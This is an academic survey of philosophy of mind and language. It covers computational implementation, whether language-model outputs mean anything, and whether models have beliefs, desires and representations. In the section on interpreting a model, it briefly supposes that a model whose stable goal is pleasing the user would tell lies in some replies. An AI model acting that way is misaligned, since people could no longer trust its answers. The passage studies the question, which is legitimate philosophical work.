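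The device with three levels is a harder test, because its two groupings are more than different names for the same states. Ma and Kanai suggest choosing the level of detail by a measure such as effective information. Roughly, this is the number of bits the output gives us about the inputs when we set every combination of inputs equally often. It is about 0.99 bits if we distinguish all three levels, and about 0.81 under either grouping into two. The description with three levels therefore scores highest, and under that description the device computes neither AND nor OR. This result doesn't depend on what anyone calls the voltages. But Ma and Kanai concede that different measures can select different levels, and that someone has to fix the boundaries and interventions first.

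That concession is central for Bishop and his colleague Slawomir Nasuto, who side with Lerchner in *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026). They argue that if two machines made of different materials perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical with either machine. It is an abstract type that both belong to, and a mapmaker is needed to identify which systems belong to it. In their view, scientists who insist that a computational model match the real mechanism have only drawn a better map.

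### From the description to the thing described

Someone has to do the identifying when we identify which things belong to a type, but things can belong to it without being identified. Triangles of chalk and steel also share an abstract type, and some pieces of rock were triangular before anyone had thought of geometry. The fact that a description needs a describer therefore doesn't show that the thing described needs one.

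Suppose that our gate controls a factory press, which comes down only while a worker holds two buttons. Holding a button makes one of the inputs high, and a high output brings the press down. One engineer uses 1 for "held" and "down", and writes that the press comes down if the first button *and* the second are held. Another uses 1 for "released" and "up", and writes that the press stays up if the first button *or* the second is released. They have stated the same fact, and by either description, a worker who thinks that one button is enough to bring the press down is wrong. The press would still stay up whenever someone released a button, even if neither engineer had described it.

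The definition of implementation requires that a map with certain properties exist, but not that anyone has made it. The map exists in the same sense as the largest prime number below a million, which exists whether or not anyone has written it down. Putnam's proof raised the worry that there are too many maps, not that there would be none without us.

Lerchner's argument therefore seems to use "computation" in two senses. In the first, computation is the handling of symbols to which someone has assigned meanings. This does require a mapmaker, but functionalists don't claim that experience comes from it. In the second, computation is a causal organisation that a map can describe. Many functionalists do claim that experience comes from computation in this sense, but it doesn't require a mapmaker. Ma and Kanai make much the same criticism.

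Lerchner has two further arguments, which don't depend on the mapmaker. One is that simulating something doesn't produce it. For example, a computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does work out sums. Functionalists think experience is like the sums, and the glucose example doesn't show that they are wrong.

Lerchner's other argument is that what symbols stand for has no effect, because a logic gate switches when its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. Searle had likewise said that 0s and 1s have no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would answer that in a living organism, experience is itself a physical process of the right kind. He may be right, but this is a claim about what experience is, and he had promised an argument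 that didn't depend on a full theory of experience.

Bishop and Nasuto do offer the beginnings of such a theory. They think consciousness depends on metabolism, because an organism has to keep itself alive and so has something at stake in what happens to it. As evidence, they describe a robot that Nasuto and colleagues connected to a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and controlled its movements, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough without a whole organism's metabolism. But the experiment doesn't favour their view over functionalism, because a culture of neurons lacks most of the organisation of a rat's brain as well as the rat's body. And if consciousness does require metabolism, today's computers aren't conscious, whether or not their computing depends on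 an interpreter.

### Literal computing and relative computing

Frances Egan, an American philosopher of cognitive science, separates computing from representing. Her paper *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* uses David Marr's theory of how the visual system detects edges. According to Marr, the visual system applies a mathematical function that smooths out noise in the image and calculates how brightness changes from point to point. The theory maps physical states, perhaps the firing of groups of neurons, to the function's inputs and outputs. A state that maps to an input causes the system to enter the state that maps to the corresponding output. This causal organisation is a real property of the system, so Egan holds that the system literally computes the function.

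For Egan, if the neurons compute the function, it follows trivially that they represent its numerical inputs and outputs. Saying that they represent edges adds a further claim, which Egan regards as a gloss that theorists use to explain how the calculation helps an animal see in its normal surroundings. If Egan is right, a biologist can describe a frog's visual system as detecting flies or food, depending on what needs explaining, and the computation will be the same. Millikan and Neander would object that the animal's evolutionary history restricts what the biologist may say.

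Michael Kirchhoff criticises Egan's view in his book *The Idealized Mind*. He denies that brains literally compute such functions, because the functions are idealisations and neurons are noisy. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he compares computational models to the ideal gas law, whose derivation ignores the forces between molecules. We use the law for real gases without believing that those forces are zero. Egan replies that laptops are noisy too, so by this reasoning nothing would compute. It is more plausible that the models are approximately true. Our gate never receives exactly 5 volts, but its output still depends on both inputs.

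Curtis-Trudel holds that a physical system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme. He is willing to grant Putnam that a rock implements every automaton, each under a different scheme, but denies that this makes computation trivial. He borrows a comparison from the German logician Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for "the number", they won't know whether to say 52, for the cards, or one, for the pack. Once you ask how many *cards* there are, only 52 is right. Similarly, Curtis-Trudel says, once we have chosen a scheme, we still have to investigate the system to find out which computation it implements.

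Computations can explain a laptop's behavior if we interpret its physical states under the scheme its engineers used. To sort a list of *n* items, a method called selection sort takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*², while merge sort takes about *n* log *n*. For 1,000 items, that is about a million steps against 10,000. If a laptop implemented both methods at once, we couldn't explain why it was slow by saying that it used selection sort, but under the engineers' scheme it uses only one of them.

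The choice of scheme isn't arbitrary either. Engineers design chips to have two stable ranges of voltage, so it makes sense to group the voltages that way. Which range we call 0 is a convention, and some early computers used the opposite convention. As with a temperature scale, everyone who applies the engineers' scheme correctly to the same chip will get the same result.

For Curtis-Trudel, which scheme is relevant depends on what people want to build or explain. This works for sorting lists, but it is hard to accept for experience, because whether a robot is in pain can't depend on someone's research project. Chalmers similarly says that if having a mind is an objective matter, we can't exclude Putnam's strange states as "unnatural" without an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states. Curtis-Trudel leaves open whether some schemes are objectively privileged. Functionalists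 about experience have to settle this, unless they can show that experience depends only on what all the acceptable schemes have in common.

The two bytes in memory don't require a privileged scheme for labeling states as 0 or 1. Suppose a program sends them to a printer. Under the usual labels, the printer receives 72 and 105. If we swap the labels, it receives 183 and 150, and its code pairs those numbers with "H" and "i". It prints "Hi" under both schemes.

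## Whether the words a language model produces mean anything

A printer that prints "Hi" is usually reproducing a greeting that a person typed, whereas a chatbot's text usually wasn't written by a person. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of human writing to predict which piece of text comes next. It produces text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Suppose it prints "A bat is stuck in the window". Does this sentence mean anything, and if so, what gives it that meaning?

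The interpreter here is the user who reads the chatbot's text. If the words mean something only because the user takes them to, they are a clear example of meaning that depends on an interpreter. If they mean something however the user interprets them, that meaning has to come from somewhere else, even though no person wrote them.

### Two kinds of bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

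1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the sentences they produce have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If it is false, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though no reasonable listener would have taken it that way.

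Speakers can also borrow an intention from someone else. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat it is about, she can still report that someone said a bat is stuck in the window. Her "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant. But it would be odd for her to assert the original sentence herself if she knew only that the thing was one kind of bat or the other.

Pronouns raise the same problem. On reading "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will think Maya was wearing her own glasses. Readers who know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses will think Sita was wearing them. Either woman could also have been wearing the other's glasses, which makes four readings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct.

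Other sentences depend on an unstated comparison. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, and the average height at his age is between 102 and 109 centimetres. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the comparison is with people in general. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye give ChatGPT as their source for the average.)

These cases leave open that a model could print meaningful sentences without such words, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. An expression is only a shape or a sound, and the conventions that give it a meaning are arbitrary. In Canada, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in Britain it can be about the back of a car. To use the sentence with one of these meanings, a speaker has to follow one set of conventions rather than the other, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye think takes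 an intention. But like Humpty Dumpty, Sita can't simply choose a meaning, so she can't use the sentence to talk about a car among Canadians in Toronto.

Sita needn't be able to put such an intention into words. She has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of equipment. If a thought containing the first concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends the word to mean the animal.

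The general argument is weaker than the examples. As with the "plague" in the *New York Times*, convention can give a printed word a meaning that its writer didn't intend. That writer still intended to write English, but it isn't clear why every use of a word should need such an intention. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes up the philosopher Emma Borg's point that people may need intentions to set up a convention but not each time they follow it.

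The examples also don't fully support the conclusion, because a sentence can be indeterminate between two meanings without being meaningless. If nothing decides which kind of bat a chatbot's sentence is about, other subjects are still ruled out, and on both readings it means that something is stuck in a window.

### How a model handles the word

The second premise rests on how language models work. A program first splits text into tokens, which are strings of characters that occur often, and gives each token a number. Tokens needn't be words, so "Jackson" might become "Ja", "ck" and "son". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this splitting loses even the information about which units have a meaning. The model then represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Finally, the model learns only to predict tokens, and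 a network of the same design could learn from brain scans or proteins instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens go together, and that the only thing it could intend is to predict the next one.

Their claim about vectors is true only of the first step. Grindrod explains that a transformer, the design behind current models, repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the words around it. "Bank" therefore ends up with different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about money. Likewise, the state that leads a model to print "bat" after a question about flying mammals differs from the one that leads it to do so after a question about cricket.

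On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, which bat Sita means depends on the inner states that lead her to speak. They can answer that a vector could stand for many different things, but Kripke's sceptic would say the same of anything in Sita's head. So their description of tokens and vectors is not enough to show that models lack the relevant intentions, though models may still lack them.

### Learning from text without a meaning

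If chatbots print meaningless text, it is surprising that people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with a version of Putnam's story about an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand. In their version, someone named Sita finds the trail and automatically reads it as English, though she would agree on reflection that it has no meaning. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say she gives the trail "ersatz meaning", and they think users give chatbots' text ersatz meaning in the same way.

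Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." You will take "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading answers your question and is likely to teach you something. But according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a user who took it to mean a cricket bat wouldn't strictly have misunderstood the sentence, because it had no meaning to understand.

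This view is close to interpreter relativism about text from machines, which implies that if a chatbot prints "Take no more than two tablets", a patient who takes it to mean "at least two" has chosen a dangerous reading but hasn't misread anything. But the idea of pretence allows a stricter standard. If we pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence, we have to ask what such a speaker would mean by it, and the answer is the same for every patient.

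Pretence also doesn't explain why so many of a chatbot's sentences turn out to be true. Someone who pretended that ant trails were sentences would learn nothing about bats from them. The obvious difference is that the model learned from text by people who knew about bats, so its output is connected to their words, unlike the ant's trail.

### The octopus

The best-known earlier argument is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something people can use *e* to communicate. People usually communicate about things outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns only from the expressions can't work out what each one is paired with.

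Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. This works for small talk. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can get by with something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear is chasing A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller tried a similar message on GPT-2, a language model of the time, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

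Current chatbots give sensible answers to questions about bears and catapults, so poor answers are no longer good evidence that models lack meaning. The octopus saw only the messages of two people, whereas a language model has learned from a large part of what people have written, including advice about bears. Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Developers now train models on people's ratings of their answers as well, and often on pictures, and captioned photographs do connect the word "bat" with bats.

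But better answers don't refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller already thought that A alone makes sense of the octopus's replies. Pictures don't resolve Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection either, because Sita has seen both kinds of bat and, on their view, still has to intend one of them.

Another reply is that an octopus could learn some meanings from text alone. In a 2022 paper, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggested that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. This is most plausible for "and". Anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", seems to mean *and* by the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, so a model's "and" joins statements only if the strings on either side of it already mean something. If they are right, relations between words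 can't by themselves give meaning to a whole language. But those relations could still explain part of what a model's words mean if other words get their meaning in another way.

### Talking about Peano

Bender and Koller stress that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if someone showed it one. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that people often fail this test too. Someone who has never been to the Tianzi mountains in China may be unable to recognize them but can still write about them. Their reply relies on semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

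Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). In their example, Luke reads an article that says only "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and later repeats the sentence. It is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but his use of the name traces back to him through other people's uses. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model also learns from words with a history of use, not just shapes. That history may be enough for its words to refer, whatever the model knows.

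Kripke, who did much to develop this picture of names, thought that each speaker must also intend to use the name as the person they learned it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very undemanding, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a community of speakers, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention doesn't determine which of two kinds of bat the word "bat" refers to.

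Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, also relies on Kripke's condition, and adds that a word's history can't determine what it refers to even when people use it. Wherever there was H₂O in the history of the word "water", there was also oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Ostertag notes that deferring to chemists doesn't settle this, because what they call "water" varies from one experiment to the next.

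This is much like Quine's problem about rabbits and rabbit parts, and it is a good objection to the theory that history alone determines reference. It is less damaging to the claim about models, because English speakers have already provided whatever else gives "water" its reference. Luke doesn't have to provide it again when he asks for a glass of water. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would stop a model's words from referring if they could do so without deference to earlier speakers, or if models had the right intentions.

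Cappelen and Dever proposed a theory that doesn't require such intentions in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. On this theory, a name used by a system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associated with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name Muhammad. If most of the information a bank's chatbot associated with that name came from a famous boxer, the chatbot would be talking about the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. The theory could avoid this by also counting the customer's account details as a source, since they affect what the chatbot prints. But it would then need a rule for when those details outweigh the training text.

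By 2025, Cappelen and Dever no longer thought that a theory of reference was the right place to start. We are more certain that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris than we are of any theory that explains how. They think we should be just as certain that ChatGPT has told us something about Paris when it prints "Paris is the capital of France", and they would reject any theory that implies otherwise. They also give billions of real conversations far more weight than anyone's reaction to a thought experiment about an octopus. But these conversations would have gone the same way if the text had only ersatz meaning, so they show only that users get useful answers, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny.

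### Consumers of names

Grindrod uses a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans to describe what a model can and can't do with a name. Producers in a naming practice deal with the named thing directly and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers use the name with information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can all still refer to him.

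Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored information associated with the names, and even early models had some success at tasks like recognising that "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" mentions a person, a place and an organisation. But they rely on people for any direct dealings with Barbara and the NHS.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, and so needs another way to settle which Muhammad or which bat a text is about. One option is the philosopher Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can help determine what an earlier word referred to. For example, if the user replies that the bat must be frightened, and the chatbot then explains how to release it safely, "bat" referred to an animal. Grindrod grants that the account needs much more work to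 cover words such as "that", because their reference often depends on a gesture or on what people can see.

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory that words have functions because people kept using them for what they achieved. When an ant traces the word "bat", this history plays no part in causing the ant to trace it. A model prints the word because it has learned patterns in how people use it, and those patterns exist because people found the word useful. The printed word therefore belongs to the same lineage as theirs, even if the model intends nothing by it.

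### The comparison with a library

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. On this view, models have no beliefs or intentions, and their text has only derivative meaning, inherited from what people wrote. If a page of a biography flies into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" on the copy is still about Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make the copy.

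Language models also print sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how these could inherit a meaning by comparing simpler programs:

- **Copying whole passages.** The output means what the original meant, as with a photocopier.
- **Picking single words at random.** Such a program might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by a fluke. "Shakespeare" would still refer to the poet, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance put its words together.
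- **Swapping the names in a sentence.** If the program prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false but has a meaning. Its words come from human text, and the program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence.

To produce meaningful text, a language model has to preserve more than grammar, because a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model also preserves intelligibility, so that someone could understand its text using the conventions of English. Models nearly always produce intelligible text when they learn from intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if they learned from it.

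Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning but deny that language models preserve meaning. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model trained on that text would print exactly what our models print. They infer that models are sensitive to the statistics of text and not to whether the text is intelligible.

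But a photocopier would also print the same page if the biography were in English\*, and the copy would mean something different because the original did. Besides, people who speak English\* understand it, so the example changes what the sentences mean without making them unintelligible. Ambiguity is a harder problem for Lederman and Mahowald. A model's "bat" comes from a huge number of human uses, some about animals and some about sport, rather than from one earlier sentence, as a photocopier's does. The surrounding text would have to determine which of these uses count.

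### Marion Starlight

A word can inherit a reference only if someone has already used it to refer to the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a historical person and give true facts about them under an invented name, without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody had used the name for him before, it can't have inherited that reference. They call this the novel reference problem.

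They also describe a harder case, which they didn't test. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because the picture didn't exist.

The new name might get its reference from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers during training, the model's developers, or the user, but each proposal faces an objection. Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model could also do the task without being trained on ratings. The developers may have a general intention that covers text they never thought of, as a calculator's designers do for sums. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could print meaningful text. The user might intend the name to refer to whomever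 the text describes, but if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, the name would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well.

Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to the reader more promising. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever suggest interpreting a system in the way that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. A user who takes "Marion Starlight" to be Robespierre learns some history, so on this view the name refers to Robespierre. Users can't choose just any reading, because they would learn nothing from most readings.

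The objection is that too many things would have meaning on this view. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that croaks only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". An English speaker could use it to predict the weather, but the frog hasn't used an English word. Its croak means rain only in the sense that smoke means fire. Requiring that a word also come from people who used it, as a chatbot's "bat" does, would exclude the frog. But it would also exclude "Marion Starlight", because nobody had used that name for Robespierre.

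If models have intentions of their own, they can introduce names as people do, by intending them to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count novel reference as some evidence that models have intentions. The example of "Marion Starlight" is weak evidence, because it isn't clear that the name refers to Robespierre in particular. His ally Louis Antoine de Saint-Just was born in the same century, sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day, so much of the description fits him too. A person who invented the name would have had one of them in mind. If nothing in GPT-4 picks out one of the two, the name may only stand for whoever fits the description, which consists of old words. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a simpler view, on which most of a model's text has derivative meaning but its new names have none.

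The table applies each view to a sentence a model copies from a book, a new sentence it writes with existing words, and a name it invents.

| What gives the text its meaning | "Shakespeare was born in 1564" (copied) | "A bat is stuck in the window" (new) | "Marion Starlight" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | It has a meaning only if the model preserves the author's, as a photocopier does. | It means nothing. | It refers to nobody. |
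| The community's use of the words (Mandelkern and Linzen) | It is about Shakespeare. | It has a meaning, but the word's history alone doesn't decide which kind of bat. | It has no history of use for anyone to rely on. |
| A practice in which the model is a consumer (Grindrod) | It is about Shakespeare. | It has a meaning, and later conversation may settle which kind of bat. | There is no practice yet for the model to join. |
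| Inheritance from human text (Lederman and Mahowald) | It means what the original meant. | It has a meaning, and the surrounding text may settle which kind of bat. | There is nothing to inherit. |
| What the reader can learn (Cappelen and Dever's book of 2021) | It is about Shakespeare. | It is about whichever kind of bat teaches the reader most. | It refers to Robespierre if that reading teaches the reader most. |

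Inheritance is the most convincing of these accounts for ordinary text in established words, because it explains both why the text makes sense and why it is often true. On this account, the user has no special authority over what the text means. The conventions for "no", "more" and "two" existed before the model did, so a patient who takes a chatbot's "no more than two tablets" to mean at least two has misread it, just as they would have if a pharmacist had written it.

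## Whether a language model can understand or mean something itself

A photocopier can produce a meaningful sentence about Shakespeare without understanding it. If a chatbot's text inherits its meaning from human writing, the same could be true of the chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a person who doesn't speak French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically. Unlike the photocopier, this person has beliefs and desires, whether or not they mean anything by the sentences. So to find out whether a language model believes, intends or understands anything, we have to look at more than the meaning of its text.

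The evidence needed to show that a language model understands or means something depends on the theory of meaning. An interpretationist asks whether an ideal interpreter would make the best sense of the model's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who explains meaning by causes or functions asks whether the model's internal states have the right connections to the world. Those who think intentionality comes from experience need to know whether the model has experiences, and nobody knows how to establish that.

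Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of the two. They conclude that language models have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether models have the right dispositions to act.

### Where Balzac was married

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, divides theories of belief into deep and shallow ones. On a deep theory, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and helps to cause behaviour. On a shallow theory, such as Dennett's, to have a belief is to behave in ways that fit it, however the system works inside. Frankish adopts a shallow theory because it gives language models the best chance of having beliefs.

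Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and which town Sally should visit to see where Balzac, her favourite author, got married. It answered "no" to the first question and Berdychiv to the other two. Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On a shallow theory, that is a good reason to say the model had the belief.

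But beliefs alone don't explain why people speak. People who answer a question usually want to inform someone, and they have such desires because they are social creatures who need each other's help. A language model doesn't have to feed itself, reproduce or keep its friends, so Frankish sees no reason to credit it with a desire to inform, advise or warn anyone. His dilemma is that treating the model as a speaker with beliefs is the only practical way to predict its replies, but it is implausible that the model has the desires that would explain why it speaks.

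To solve this, Frankish compares the model to a chess computer. We predict the computer's moves by assuming that it wants to play chess, without assuming that it enjoys winning or needs to pass the time. He suggests that a language model likewise has a single basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to give an informative, truthful, relevant and clear reply. On this view, a chatbot that prints "Take no more than two tablets" believes a good deal about tablets but isn't warning anybody. Frankish calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

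One could object that a player of this game needs beliefs only about sentences. Perhaps the model believes that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good move, and believes nothing about Balzac. Frankish suspects that we would predict the same replies whether we said the model had beliefs about Balzac or only about sentences. If so, a shallow theory treats these as two ways of saying the same thing. This is hard to accept, because a belief about a novelist seems very different from a belief about a sentence. If behaviour can't show which kind of belief the model has, we have a reason to look inside it.

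The chat game also describes current models less well than it described ChatGPT 3.5. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point to coding agents, language models that can use tools such as code editors. An agent divides a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and changes its plan if a test fails. Assuming that the agent wants the program to work helps us predict that it will reopen a file after a failed test. Frankish could call this desire a means of playing the chat game, but he defines every move in the game as a piece of text, and running a program or changing a file is more than that.

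Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations about attributing desires to agents:

- **The goals come from the user.** This is the weakest reservation, since an employee whose manager sets the afternoon's task can still want to finish it.
- **Each session starts from a blank slate.** This matters for lasting beliefs, but it doesn't apply to systems that save notes and read them in the next session.
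- **Behaviour depends on a patchwork of influences.** These include the original training text, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and no clear ranking of goals unites them. If a small change of wording makes an agent pursue something quite different, attributing a desire to it predicts little.

### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever think that a few ordinary observations are enough to establish much more than Frankish allows. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

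1. ChatGPT understands questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and answers them correctly.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
3. Answering is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
4. Anything that chooses actions to achieve its goals can reason.
5. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and can reason.

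The first step assumes what many critics deny. Cappelen and Dever defend it by pointing out that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and hardly ever mistake a pavement for something with beliefs or a neighbour for a machine. They also warn against treating odd mistakes as proof that there is no mind, since small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

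Cappelen and Dever offer these steps as evidence, not definitions, so they hold that answering is strong evidence of knowledge without claiming that knowledge consists in answering. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they argue that the mere possibility of Block's machine, which converses using a lookup table, doesn't undermine our evidence that ChatGPT understands us.

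The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced it. If we found Jones on a film set, the knife would be very weak evidence. Developers train language models on text by people who understood what they were writing, so we should expect fluent answers from a good imitator whether or not it understands anything. Our past success in spotting minds also came in a world where nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Answers to new problems are therefore better evidence than answers to familiar questions. Cappelen and Dever asked Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, how many results are possible when four people run a race that ends with exactly one tie, between two of them. The right answer is 36, because six pairs could tie, and the pair and the other two runners can then finish in six orders. Claude can give both the answer and these steps.

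Other critics grant that a model's states are about things but say this aboutness is only derived, because it comes from the people whose words the model learned. Cappelen and Dever reply that much of our own aboutness has a similar source. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned the word "quark" from other people. On some theories, even her perceptions have their content because evolution shaped her eyes and brain. If an outside source doesn't prevent Alex from having beliefs, it shouldn't prevent ChatGPT from having them either.

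This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs can't come from other people's words, but it doesn't show whether a language model is more like Nanay's student of French or Dennett's coin slot. That depends on whether the model's states have content its users didn't give them.

### The network, the conversation and the character

Suppose you ask a chatbot to play the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, and it prints that the Sun goes round the Earth. Whether it believes this depends on whether "it" means the language model or the character the model is playing.

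| What we interpret | What we might attribute to it | What this helps us to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The character | The belief that the Sun goes round the Earth | How "Ptolemy" will answer a question about eclipses |
| The system in this conversation | The belief that the Earth goes round the Sun, and the aim of playing Ptolemy | That it will give the modern view if you end the game |
| The trained network | A tendency to treat the Earth as going round the Sun unless a prompt suggests otherwise | What it will print in most new conversations |

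An interpreter who attributes the ancient view to the character doesn't contradict one who attributes the modern view to the system, because they are describing different things. In the same way, one person can discuss what Hamlet thinks while another discusses what the actor playing him thinks.

Frankish takes the believer to be a physical copy of the model on a server. GPT-4 in the abstract is one model however many computers run it, but he rejects this as the believer because abstract things don't cause anything. He does see a case for counting each chat session as a separate believer. This would help make sense of another trial of his experiment, in which ChatGPT replied that Balzac was married in Paris. The two answers could then come from two short-lived believers who disagree, rather than from one confused believer.

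Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They consider the same solution, which treats a session about poetry and a session of chess as involving two agents with different goals. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different replies, in which case some of them would be lies.

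Even within one conversation, a language model may not have the intentions it seems to have. Murray Shanahan and colleagues discussed a chatbot that plays twenty questions and has supposedly thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. An interpreter who thought it had secretly chosen an object would be wrong. If a model first writes its choice in notes that the user can't see, an interpreter could be right about that choice.

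Interpreters can still differ in what they count as a belief. Frankish notes that some care mostly about prediction, while others also expect a believer to have certain feelings. A chatbot may believe that Berdychiv is in Ukraine by the first standard but not by the second. But he thinks each standard can pick out a real pattern. Once we specify the standard and what we are applying it to, whether the chatbot meets it doesn't depend on who is asking.

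### What training selects for

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes a text, the weights produce temporary patterns of activity called activations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that activations meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world.

| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
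|---|---|---|
| Information | The state varies with what it represents. | Researchers can work out from a model's activations where a city is or when an event happened. |
| Causal power | The state affects what the system does. | If researchers edit a state that marks a word as plural, the model should go on to prefer "apple" to "apples". |
| Reasoning | States combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. | A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it combines separately stored facts to answer a question. |
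| Structure | Relations between the states mirror relations between the things. | In models that have seen only text, the vectors for colour words are arranged partly as people perceive the colours. |
| Selection | A process like evolution produced the state. | Training keeps changes to the weights that make the model's predictions more accurate. |

Cats affect a model that has only read about them, because they cause people to write about cats and this text affects the model. This answers some causal theorists, who will object to the first row that cats have never caused anything in such a model. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representation doesn't always need a direct causal link. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other and both are caused by falling air pressure.

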